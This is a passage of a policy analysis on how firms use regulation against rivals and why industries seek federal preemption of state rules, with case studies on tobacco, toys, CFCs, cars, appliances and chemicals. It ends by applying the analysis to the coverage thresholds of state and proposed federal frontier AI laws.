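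One of the three firms has to leave, and the arithmetic does not determine which. Hviid and Olczak assume that one well-placed firm can raise everyone's costs. They argue that the others will expect that firm to stay, because it would be foolish to raise costs and then leave when it could have kept its profit of 4 by doing nothing. This reasoning works less well in politics, where several companies may back a bill and legislators have reasons of their own. If the three firms were equally likely to be the one that leaves, each would expect a profit of two-thirds of 6.5, or about 4.3, barely more than the 4 it already has. If leaving also cost a firm more than 1, for instance in equipment it could not resell, the gamble would not be worth taking.

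So only a firm that is fairly sure of surviving has a strong reason to want a higher fixed cost. Lawmakers can also weaken the effect by exempting small firms. The frontier AI laws, for example, apply their heaviest duties only to firms with revenue above a threshold.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture concerns who controls a law or an agency, though people often use the term for any rule that benefits an industry. It does not require that any competitor suffer. The standard example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) retells the historian Gabriel Kolko's account, which was controversial at first but later widely accepted. Farmers and shippers were angry about freight charges, and railroad executives came to see regulation as inevitable and then as useful, because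 it might end the price wars they had failed to stop by agreement. Nearly all the railroads supported the commission, and the people at risk were their customers.

Raising rivals' costs normally divides an industry, because some firms must lose. A rule can also raise rivals' costs without regulatory capture. A legislature may adopt a demanding rule for good reasons, after an honest debate, and one firm may still profit because it can comply more easily than its rivals.

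The economist Bruce Yandle explained how such rules attract enough support to pass. While reviewing proposed regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in eliminating costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) he compared them to the bootleggers of the American South. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers supported the same laws because the closures removed their competition for a day.

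Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that the two groups care about different parts of a law. Baptists might also have backed a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they wanted to limit competition without reducing drinking. The details of a rule can therefore show who helped write it. Yandle looked for requirements to use a particular technology, exemptions for existing plants, and stricter limits for new ones. His best example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal. Most environmental groups approved, as did eastern producers of dirty coal, whose western competitors lost the advantage of selling cleaner coal.

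Yandle's theory is about the coalition and adds little about whether a given firm will profit. In his example of the northern spotted owl, court decisions and regulations in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared, and its profit in the first quarter of 1992 rose 81 percent to $86.6 million. Weyerhaeuser profited as the residual demand model predicts, but a firm's profit from a rule is weak evidence that the firm was behind it.

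### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Tobacco is the most often cited case and the best documented. In the 1990s Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, joined other cigarette companies in suing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop it from regulating tobacco. In February 2000, a month before the Supreme Court ruled for the companies, Philip Morris began to support FDA regulation, and it then spent years lobbying for it. According to Barker, company representatives met congressional staff, helped write legislation and showed polling data to reluctant Republicans. The company criticized two early bills in public while backing them in private.

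A bill of this kind passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act became law in June 2009. The act allowed the FDA to set standards for cigarettes and to reduce their nicotine, but not to eliminate it. It also required stronger warnings, limited marketing to young people, and banned most flavourings but not menthol. Companies needed FDA clearance to sell a product that had not been on the market by February 2007, an example of the lighter treatment of existing products that Yandle described.

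A company with the best-known brand can accept limits on advertising that make it hard for rivals to win over its customers. Philip Morris sold 50.4 percent of American cigarettes in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Reynolds American, which made Camel, had about 28 percent, according to Investor's Business Daily. Reynolds and the third-largest company, Lorillard, opposed the bill. Oneindia (2007) reported that some critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and quoted a Morningstar analyst as saying that Reynolds did not want Camel to be stuck at a tenth of the market. A Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that the measure was the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Soon after the law took effect, Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller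 companies sued to block parts of it. Philip Morris is not among the plaintiffs named in the FDA's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009).

Small discount manufacturers were the other likely losers. A Citigroup analyst quoted in *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations* called them the greatest threat to the industry's profits. He expected the law to raise their costs and to increase profits by reducing competition. Cigarettes fit the model well because smokers cut back only a little when prices rise, so much of any cost imposed on small competitors would be passed on in higher prices.

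The evidence on motive is much less clear. Barker, who thought the bill would serve Philip Morris and harm the FDA, still called the split in the industry a mystery. Advertising limits might increase Philip Morris's share of cigarette sales, but they would probably reduce total sales. A 1998 settlement with the states had already left cigarette makers few ways to advertise, and the First Amendment limited how much further the FDA could restrict advertising.

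Philip Morris also had reasons for supporting FDA regulation that had nothing to do with Reynolds. Its stock had lost $83.2 billion in value in 1998 and 1999. In internal documents that became public through litigation, the company described FDA regulation as part of a plan to look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. Its own market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, a figure that UCSF (2005) reported with a warning about any bill the company liked. The bill also appealed to the company because it would have displaced some state and local rules. Givel (2005), in *Philip Morris' FDA Gambit*, argued that under the legislation tobacco would have remained a legal and profitable product used by millions. Some of the company's opponents, including the chief lobbyist of the American Lung Association,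 came to think that it had sincerely changed its position.

Later events only partly support the theory. Philip Morris still sold close to half of American cigarettes ten years after the law passed, keeping its lead but not extending it. Lorillard, which had warned that the law would favour its larger rivals, gained market share afterwards. Its main brand, Newport, was a menthol cigarette, which the law did not ban. A federal appeals court upheld most of the act in 2012 but struck down its ban on colour and images in most tobacco advertising, removing part of the restriction that Reynolds had feared most. The law's effect on the discount makers is hard to isolate because the federal cigarette tax rose steeply in April 2009.

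Philip Morris asked for a strict rule, and its largest competitors expected to lose from it. But burdening competitors was probably one of the company's several motives, and perhaps a smaller one than gaining legitimacy and protection in court.

### Mattel and the 2008 toy-testing law

In the summer of 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, recalled millions of toys made in China. Some had lead paint, and many more contained small magnets that children could swallow. The industry's trade association, with support from Mattel and its main competitor, Hasbro, then asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in the summer of 2008, with one vote against it in the House.

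The law lowered the permitted amount of lead, restricted certain plastic softeners, and required manufacturers to have children's products tested by an accredited outside laboratory. A company's own laboratory could qualify if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that it was protected from management pressure. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Critics saw this as proof that Mattel had obtained a law that forced its competitors to pay outsiders for work Mattel could do itself.

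Small toymakers faced a fixed cost of the kind in Hviid and Olczak's model. A manufacturer has to test each design, however few copies it sells. A $1,000 test adds $20 to the cost of each toy truck in a batch of 50 and a fifth of a cent to each one in a batch of 500,000. Makers of handmade toys warned that the law would put them out of business.

But these firms sold very few toys, and most of them hardly competed with Mattel. In the residual demand formula, a cost that falls on a tiny part of the market has little effect on the price. Hasbro and the other large companies could spread the cost of testing as Mattel did, so a testing requirement would have been a poor way for Mattel to weaken its serious competitors.

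The recalls offer a simpler explanation. Parents had lost confidence in toys, and Mattel more than anyone needed them to regain it. Consumer groups already wanted a tougher law, and after the recalls Congress would probably have passed one whatever Mattel said. The company's influence is clearer in the provision on company laboratories than in the fact that the law passed.

The small toymakers also organized better than the theory predicts. They formed the Handmade Toy Alliance, and the commission repeatedly postponed enforcement of many of the testing requirements. In 2011 Congress eased the requirements for manufacturers with annual sales of $1 million or less, on products made in batches of up to 7,500. The testing rules remained in force for the firms that made most of the country's toys.

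### Du Pont and the phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Du Pont, the largest producer, made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs. It fought regulation for more than a decade, partly through an industry group called the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

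In 1986 the alliance and Du Pont came out in favour of international limits. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. In March 1988 Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments later agreed to a complete phase-out, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996.

The argument that Du Pont did this for profit seems persuasive. The patents on CFCs had expired long before, many companies made them, and margins were low. The substitutes were much harder to make and sold for several times the price, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still legal. A phase-out would end the CFC market and create one for substitutes that only a few companies had the research and capital to supply. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, who studied the company's strategy, argued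 in 1997 that this prospect was central to its support for a ban.

The early limits also protected existing producers. The Environmental Protection Agency gave out rights to make CFCs in proportion to what each company had produced in 1986, so newcomers got none. As supply shrank, prices and the rights holders' profits stood to rise, much as they would under a cartel. Congress responded in 1989 by taxing ozone-depleting chemicals, which took back part of the windfall.

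Other evidence suggests otherwise. Du Pont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, which a company planning to force a switch would not do. It also faced competition, because the British company ICI and the American company Allied-Signal developed substitutes too. In early March 1988 Du Pont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. The company reversed itself within weeks, after a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, doubts that a head start in substitutes explains the company's change of position.

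Foreign competition also helps explain Du Pont's support for limits in 1986. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but most European countries had not. American producers expected more federal rules and preferred a treaty that would also bind their foreign competitors. Such a treaty raises rivals' costs, but only by imposing costs that the firm already bears or soon will. The resulting treaty cut CFC use in every major economy and enriched some of the companies that had made CFCs.

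## Why industries ask for federal law once states act

Industries that have resisted federal regulation for years sometimes ask for it soon after a few states pass strict laws, usually on the condition that the federal law stops states from going further. This is defensive preemption. To want it, a firm only has to fear what the states may do next more than it dislikes what Congress is offering now. This can happen even without heavy duplicated paperwork or a rival that the rule would hurt more.

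### How state laws bring both sides to Congress

The idea goes back to a 1985 article by the legal scholars E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, who wanted to debunk the belief that federal environmental statutes came from a well-intentioned Congress. According to *Timing and form of federal regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007), they traced the first significant federal air pollution laws partly to lobbying by the car and soft coal industries, which faced differing and increasingly strict state laws and wanted uniform federal standards to override them.

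DeShazo and Freeman combined this with an older account of why environmentalists seek federal law. States may weaken their rules to attract factories, which scholars call a race to the bottom. Pollution also drifts across state lines, so the state that produces it has little reason to stop it. A federal minimum helps with both problems because it makes the laxest states tighten their rules. DeShazo and Freeman thought neither problem explained the demand for a federal climate law. After some states passed climate laws, environmentalists went to Congress because action by only some states did not satisfy them, and industry went to ask for one rule that would preempt the state laws. DeShazo and Freeman call this convergence "hitting the regulatory sweet spot". The two sides agree that Congress should act, then fight over how strict the law should be and whether states may exceed it.

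In 2007 companies expected Congress to pass a climate law before long, probably with a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The House passed such a bill in June 2009. In return for federal limits, it would have given industry some preemption by suspending state cap-and-trade programmes for six years. The Senate never voted on it.

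A rival theory better explains why federal climate legislation failed. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that older industrial states were already moving to regulate air pollution, and gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed states. A climate law, by contrast, would have hurt most states in the short and medium term. Defensive preemption explains why an industry starts lobbying for a federal law, but whether the law passes depends on how many members of Congress represent places that would gain from it.

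### The firm's choice

Suppose that three states regulate a product that a firm sells in one version everywhere. Their rules are lax, and meeting them costs the firm 4. Dealing with two extra regimes costs another 2 in all. With probability p, at least one state adopts a strict rule, which raises the cost of compliance from 4 to 20. If Congress does nothing, the firm's expected cost is

4(1 − p) + 20p + 2 = 6 + 16p

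Now Congress offers a federal rule that costs 10 to meet. If the rule is a ceiling, the firm pays 10 and nothing more. If it is a floor, the firm pays 10 while the states stay lax and 20 if one of them turns strict, and it still has the extra regimes to deal with:

10(1 − p) + 20p + 2 = 12 + 10p

| Chance of a strict state rule | No federal law | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
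| 0.1 | 7.6 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 20.4 | 10 | 21 |

The firm opposes the ceiling when p is 0.1 and supports it when p is 0.5, although the federal rule is the same in both cases. Its preference changes at p = 0.25. It opposes the floor at every value in the table, because a floor adds a federal cost and leaves the state threat in place. The comparison understates the floor's cost, because it omits the cost of a federal filing on top of the three state ones.

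The firm would pay at most 6 + 16p for a ceiling, and uniformity accounts for 2 of that. A rise in p from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 6.4, more than three times the contribution of uniformity. A firm will therefore accept a stricter federal rule as the threat from the states grows, but only if that rule removes the threat.

Safety advocates who care about the firm's spending on safety, not its paperwork, can expect 4 + 16p from the states and should reject any ceiling that requires less. At p = 0.5 their minimum is 12, while the firm will accept up to 14. A ceiling costing 10 would suit the firm but give the advocates less than they expect from the states. The gap between the two limits is always 2, the cost of the extra regimes, and if both sides have the same expectations, that saving is all they have to share. A bargain is easier to reach if the firm thinks strict state laws are more likely than the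 advocates do, or if it would pay something to end the uncertainty.

Several assumptions drive these results:

- **A strict state rule binds the firm everywhere.** Suppose instead that the firm could make a separate version for the strict state, which buys a fifth of its output, and that costs are proportional to sales. A strict rule would then raise its costs from 4 to 7.2, and the firm would refuse a ceiling costing 10 even if the strict rule were certain.
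- **The alternatives are a federal rule costing 10 or none.** A laxer ceiling would suit the firm better at every value of p, so the model, like compliance cost, cannot explain why a firm would ask for a strict one.
- **The federal rule costs what its text implies, and it lasts.** A firm that expects weak enforcement can agree to strict wording.
- **The firm cannot change p.** In practice it can lobby state legislatures. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower its expected cost from 14 to 9.2, so if the lobbying cost less than 0.8 the firm would do better without the ceiling.

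### Cars: a ceiling with a hole for California

California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did. In 1964 a state board approved exhaust-control devices made by independent suppliers, and under state law this required carmakers to install controls on their 1966 models. The companies had told California that they could not do so before 1967, but they met the deadline with their own equipment. Other states, including New York, were also considering rules.

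After years of opposing federal controls, the carmakers accepted them in 1965, when Congress directed the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to set national emission standards. These took effect with 1968 models and closely followed California's. But the 1965 act did not expressly forbid states to set stricter standards, so the federal ones worked much like a minimum. The industry went back to Congress to seek a limit on what states could require.

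The Air Quality Act of 1967 barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California could obtain a federal waiver for stricter standards if it needed them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". A House committee had tried to weaken this exception, and California's members persuaded the full House to restore it. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly.

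States therefore kept a single alternative standard, which California writes and other states may adopt. Andreen, Glicksman and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*, a paper for a group that favours strong regulation, point out that this arrangement leaves carmakers with at most two sets of rules. They add that manufacturers have often chosen to sell cars nationwide that meet California's standards, and that those standards opened the way for federal ones, as with catalytic converters. In the model's terms, the 1967 act saved the industry most of the cost of separate regimes but did little to lower p.

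In 2009, carmakers accepted a strict national rule when strict state rules were almost certain, which fits the prediction for a high p. California wanted to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The Bush administration had refused it a waiver, but the Obama administration was ready to grant one. In May, President Obama announced an agreement with the car industry, California and environmental groups on national standards that raised the required fleet average to 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. *State Standards for Nationwide Products Revisited* (Klass, 2010) describes these standards as "virtually identical to the California standards".

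The next decade showed how much it matters how long a federal rule is expected to last. After the 2016 election the carmakers asked President Trump to reopen the Obama standards, and in 2018 his administration proposed to freeze them at 2020 levels and end California's power over greenhouse gases. In the simple model, this lax ceiling would be the best result available to them. Yet in June 2019 seventeen carmakers wrote to the White House and to California asking for a compromise. In July four of them, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW, made their own deal with California. They agreed to cut emissions from new cars nationwide by about 3.7 percent a year through the 2026 models, a little more slowly than under the Obama rules, and not to contest California's authority. California agreed to accept these cuts in place of its own standards.

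The lax ceiling was worth less than it looked because a court or the next president might remove it. Suppose the ceiling costs 4 if it lasts but has an even chance of being replaced by state rules costing 20. Its expected cost is 12, so a settled rule costing 10 is better. Carmakers design models years in advance, so the uncertainty itself adds to that cost. *Building Certainty into the Electric Transition*, a history of the dispute in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, says in a heading that the industry's appeal to Trump was unwise and that the industry came to hate the consequences.

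California's 1967 exception is still in dispute. In September 2019 the Trump administration withdrew the state's waiver and declared that federal fuel economy law overrode its rules. Other companies, including General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, backed the administration in court. President Biden's Environmental Protection Agency restored the waiver in 2022, but in June 2025 Congress cancelled the waivers for California's newer rules on electric cars and trucks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes California's standards, has urged the Transportation Department to revive the 2019 position that federal fuel economy law overrides them.

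### Appliances: national standards in exchange for preemption

The appliance industry's 1987 bargain is the clearest example of defensive preemption, because the threat of state regulation disappeared and came back while the product and the companies stayed much the same. The fullest account is *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* (Nadel and Goldstein, 1996), written by two participants who worked for groups that campaigned for the standards.

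California gave a new Energy Commission the power to set efficiency standards in 1974, and New York had standards for some products by 1976. Manufacturers opposed all of these standards. When President Carter proposed mandatory federal standards, manufacturers used the debate in Congress to limit the states. The 1978 law gave federal standards power to preempt state ones and required the Department of Energy to weigh their effects on manufacturers. Many in the industry believed this second requirement would keep the department from issuing any standards. Nadel and Goldstein write that, with that assurance, manufacturers generally acquiesced.

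For several years they were right. The Reagan administration opposed standards on ideological grounds and delayed them. After losing a lawsuit over the delay, it found in 1983 that standards would save too little energy to be worth setting, a decision its opponents called the "no-standard standard". The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued again, and in 1985 a federal appeals court struck the decision down. Hodges (2021) explains that this alarmed manufacturers because the federal decisions had preempted state rules, and that preemption ended when the court overturned them. No federal standards were likely for some time, and companies faced "a growing plethora of differing state regulations".

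California adopted stringent two-stage standards for refrigerators and central air conditioners in 1984, and by 1986 Arizona, Florida, Kansas, Massachusetts and New York had standards for at least one product. The home appliance industry then offered to negotiate with the Natural Resources Defense Council. By the middle of 1986 they had agreed to write efficiency levels into a statute, with a schedule of reviews running for about two decades. In return, the states and the advocates accepted stronger federal preemption of state standards. Congress passed the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act in less than three months, and President Reagan signed it in March 1987.

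The standards had real content. For a refrigerator with automatic defrost, a freezer on top and 20 cubic feet of adjusted volume, the formula in the act allowed 941 kilowatt-hours a year from 1990. The average new refrigerator had used 1,726 in 1972. Congress's *National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987* left the states with:

- their existing standards, until the federal standard for the product took effect;
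- stricter standards for the appliances that a state itself bought;
- efficiency requirements in building codes for new construction, as long as builders could comply without installing appliances better than the federal minimum;
- authority over products that had no federal standard;
- in California, a stricter refrigerator standard, adopted in 1984 but not due to start until 1992, that would apply from 1993 if the Energy Department was late in updating its own.

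States could also ask for a waiver, but the test was much harder than the one for cars. A state had to prove "unusual and compelling" local energy interests that differed substantially from the rest of the country's. Even then, the department had to refuse if opponents showed that the rule would significantly burden national manufacturing or sales. Among other factors, it had to consider whether the rule would contribute to a "proliferation" of state requirements, so the prospect that other states would copy a good standard counted against allowing it. By 2010, according to Klass, the department had never granted a waiver, and only California had asked for one, for washing machines in 2006. Over the same decades, the EPA had granted all 54 of California's requests on cars in full or in part.

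The pattern repeated with other products. Several states regulated the ballasts that control fluorescent lights, and in 1988 the manufacturers agreed to national standards at the same level. Massachusetts then passed a law requiring standards for lamps, and its legislators proposed others for electric motors. Negotiations over national rules followed, and Congress adopted the results in 1992. Nadel and Goldstein estimate that this roughly doubled the energy that federal standards saved.

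The threat from the states does not explain every company's behaviour. Carrier, an air-conditioner maker, argued in 1976 that the market would produce efficient models. It then found these models hard to sell wherever there was no standard, and began to support standards in general, including California's. Carrier wanted a rule that would create demand for something it could already make, and Du Pont may have wanted the same for substitutes for CFCs. The rest of the air-conditioning industry changed its position only after several states had acted.

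The bargain was also hard to keep. In 1994 the Energy Department proposed new standards for eight products, and some of these standards were very unpopular with manufacturers. That November, voters elected a Congress with many members hostile to regulation. Equipment manufacturers, in Nadel and Goldstein's words, tried to "incapacitate the standards program", and Congress imposed a one-year moratorium on new standards. Several states again began to consider their own standards. The industry's concession depended on the department continuing to update its standards, which a later Congress could prevent, while the states' concession stayed in force without anyone having to act.

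### Chemicals: preemption one substance at a time

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show it had chosen the least burdensome option that would protect the public. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the EPA had not met this requirement, and the agency hardly used the power again.

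The federal law let states act where the EPA had not, and in the 2000s they began to do so. Maine and Washington passed laws in 2008 on hazardous chemicals in children's products. Other states banned bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient, in baby bottles or certain flame retardants in household goods. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, called for a stronger federal law.

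Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, had spent years proposing stricter bills with little support from industry or Republicans. In 2013 he joined David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, on a compromise that the industry backed and that would have preempted much state law. Lautenberg died two weeks later. State attorneys general objected to the preemption clauses, and negotiators spent three years narrowing them. The House passed the final act, named after Lautenberg, by 403 votes to 12 in May 2016.

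The 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act made the law much stricter. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, review existing chemicals by set deadlines, and reach a finding on each new chemical before companies can make it. When it regulates a chemical, it no longer has to choose the least burdensome option.

Once the EPA has regulated a chemical or found it safe, states can no longer add restrictions on the uses and risks that the agency examined. They also have to wait while the EPA evaluates a chemical it has designated high priority, which can take about three and a half years. States kept every restriction they had adopted before 22 April 2016, and they can still act under laws in force on 31 August 2003, a date that protected California's Proposition 65 on warning labels. They also kept their reporting and monitoring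 rules, their laws on air, water and waste, and the right to enforce restrictions identical to the federal ones. The EPA can grant waivers for other state restrictions.

The order of events fits defensive preemption, but the industry also had other reasons to accept a stricter federal law. The European Union's 2006 chemicals law already required companies to register their substances and supply safety data, so large producers had paid for some of the work that such a law would demand. Retailers were also dropping products that worried their customers. The act's terms are better evidence of defensive preemption than its timing, since the industry accepted wide new federal powers and the hardest bargaining was over what states could still do.

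The EPA has also moved slowly under the new law. The first ban from its new evaluations, on chrysotile asbestos, came in March 2024. The appliance law preempts the states as soon as a federal standard exists, however old it becomes, but the chemicals law generally leaves a state free to act until the EPA takes up the substance. So Maine in 2021 and Minnesota in 2023 were able to pass broad restrictions on products containing PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals.

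### Is a ceiling worth its price?

A ceiling may be the only kind of federal law that industry will accept, but many legal scholars think it does lasting damage. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that ceilings differ from floors in kind, because a floor leaves states free to add protection and courts free to hear claims from people who suffer harm, while a ceiling places the whole decision with one institution at one time. He therefore prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice". The institution may know less than the firms it regulates, rely on outdated facts, fall under the industry's influence or fail to act. A state that notices such a mistake can correct it under a floor, but under a ceiling the mistake lasts until the institution changes its decision.

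In 1987, for example, Congress set the minimum efficiency of furnaces at 78 percent. The Energy Department did not raise it until 2007, when it chose 80 percent, effective in 2015. Klass reports that 99 percent of furnaces already met the new standard. The department had by then missed all 34 of its legal deadlines for appliance standards, and Congress's auditors estimated that the delays would cost at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030. Most states could do nothing about the delays except ask for a waiver that no state had ever received.

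A ceiling also removes the pressure that produced the federal law. In the appliance case, nearly every advance followed state action. Once Congress had preempted state rules for a product, manufacturers had less reason to agree to the next improvement. Likewise, in the model, p falls to zero after a ceiling is in place, and so does the firm's willingness to pay for anything stricter.

Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, add that the usual reasons for federal environmental law justify only floors. A stricter state rule does not hinder enforcement of the federal one and appears to advance the same goal. Defenders of ceilings therefore need a separate reason, such as the cost to firms, and must show that it outweighs the lost protection. Buzbee goes further in a later article, *Preemption Hard Look Review,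 Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship*, and treats industry requests for preemption as antiregulatory by nature. Andreen and colleagues offer some support for this view, observing that industries almost never complain of a patchwork unless state rules are tougher than the federal one.

The 1987 act is a problem for that view, because the industry's push for preemption led to national efficiency standards. Nadel and Goldstein expected these and later federal standards together to cut national energy use by more than 2.5 percent, with benefits about three times their costs. An industry can ask for preemption to reduce regulation and still end up with more regulation than before.

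Buzbee's argument about correcting mistakes also applies only to federal floors that are too low. Adler (2007) notes that a poor regulatory regime may regulate too much as well as too little, and if Congress sets a floor too high, no state can lower it. States can also set rules whose costs fall mainly on firms and customers elsewhere, and a state as large as California can then decide for the whole country. This matters less when the firms are based in the state that sets the rules. Carmakers were concentrated in Michigan, but several of the leading AI developers are based in California, which would bear part of the cost of its own mistakes.

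Defenders of ceilings say that uniformity is valuable in itself because manufacturers can plan around a single rule and make one product at scale. Some critics concede part of this. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption* accepts preemption where state rules require physically incompatible products, or where their differences would destroy large economies of scale, but considers such cases rare. Two efficiency standards for refrigerators might qualify if they forced a factory to run two production lines, while two deadlines for reporting an accident would not.

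The political argument for a federal ceiling on state rules is that it wins votes. In 2008 the two House Democrats in charge of climate legislation, John Dingell and Rick Boucher, wrote that a main reason for industry to support a national programme was "to avoid a patchwork of State, Tribal, and local regulations". Andreen and colleagues reply that Congress passed most of the major environmental laws as floors, which states may exceed. They are right, but many of those laws passed around 1970, when public pressure was unusually strong. Preemption helped bills pass by large majorities in 1987 and 2016, when there was much less pressure. The climate bill failed even though it included some preemption.

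How long the ceiling lasts can decide whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose, with the costs used above, that the chance of strict state rules is 0.1 in the first year and rises by 0.1 each year. The expected safety costs under state rules would be 5.6, 7.2, 8.8 and 10.4 in the first four years, and would average 12.8 over ten years. A federal ceiling at 10 would give more protection than the states for three years and less in every year after that. An advocate who expected this could reasonably accept a three-year ceiling and reject a permanent one.

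Klass's proposals for appliances include broader sunset provisions, under which preemption would lapse after a time, and a ratchet that would raise the standard as the best products improved. For refrigerators, the 1987 act already had a similar sunset provision. The Energy Department had to issue an updated standard by July 1989. If it had not done so by January 1990, California's strict 1984 rules would apply in California from 1993. If it still had not done so by January 1992, other states could enforce their own standards from 1995. The department missed the July deadline but issued the rule before the end of 1989, and the industry did not challenge it in court. Most other products had no such provision, and by 2007 the department had still not issued 23 of the 34 standards it owed.

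## Which developers bear the cost of frontier AI rules

A federal ceiling can benefit a frontier developer overall even if it hurts no competitor. But the rules that come with the ceiling may cost some developers much more than others, and a firm can profit from a costly rule if it burdens rivals sufficiently more. Critics say this is why the leading AI companies ask for regulation. Whether the critics are right depends on which firms the rules cover and what each would have to change.

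### Where the thresholds fall

California's drafters first set the revenue threshold for large frontier developers at $100 million. It is now $500 million in all three states. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the drafters raised the threshold in response to opponents, dropped a requirement for independent audits and required a simpler report from developers below the threshold.

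The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, has three tiers. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

| Rule | Training operations | Revenue and spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 | No test | Transparency and incident reports |
| State laws, large developers | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Published safety framework; in Illinois, a yearly audit |
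| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 | No test | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Framework, yearly audit, registration and fees |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |
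| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | Yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Risk reports every six months, outside evaluation |

The California law covers xAI, although Brookings did not name it among the covered companies. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide published while the bill was pending, named OpenAI and xAI as companies known to have crossed 10^26 operations, whereas Brookings wrote that no existing model had done so.

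The FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a member of the Canary Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly qualify. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass both financial tests, so whether they qualify depends on whether they have trained a large enough model themselves. xAI probably qualifies too, because the bill counts affiliates and SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. Companies in the middle tier are harder to identify because private labs seldom publish what they spend.

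The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies that Anthropic's proposal would cover. The proposal's compute threshold is ten times lower than the others, but its financial tests keep the list short.

Some imaginary firms show how differently these tests sort the industry:

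- A lab with no revenue spends $1.5 billion a year and trains above 10^26 operations. It would owe only the lightest duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, but all the duties in Anthropic's proposal, which requires revenue or spending where the bill requires both.
- A young company earns $30 million a year and spends $400 million, also above 10^26. Over 36 months it earns $90 million and spends $1.2 billion, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. California would not count it as large, and Anthropic's proposal would not cover it.
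- A company earns $700 million a year from AI but never trains a model above 5 × 10^25 operations. Only Anthropic's proposal would reach it.

The lab without revenue resembles Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts its value at $32 billion. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act used only revenue to decide which developers it covered, so a lab like this could have trained frontier models without any obligations under it. The bill applies its transparency and incident reporting rules to such labs, but not its safety framework and audit rules, because a developer with less than $50 million in revenue stays in the bottom tier however much it spends.

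Coverage could also shrink over time. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Governor Newsom convened, warned against relying on training compute alone, partly because better algorithms need less of it to reach the same capability. In a few years, training a dangerous model might therefore take fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework makes the same point and suggests adding a threshold based on what a model can do.

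### A $20 million compliance bill

Suppose that meeting a frontier safety law costs $20 million a year whatever the size of the developer.

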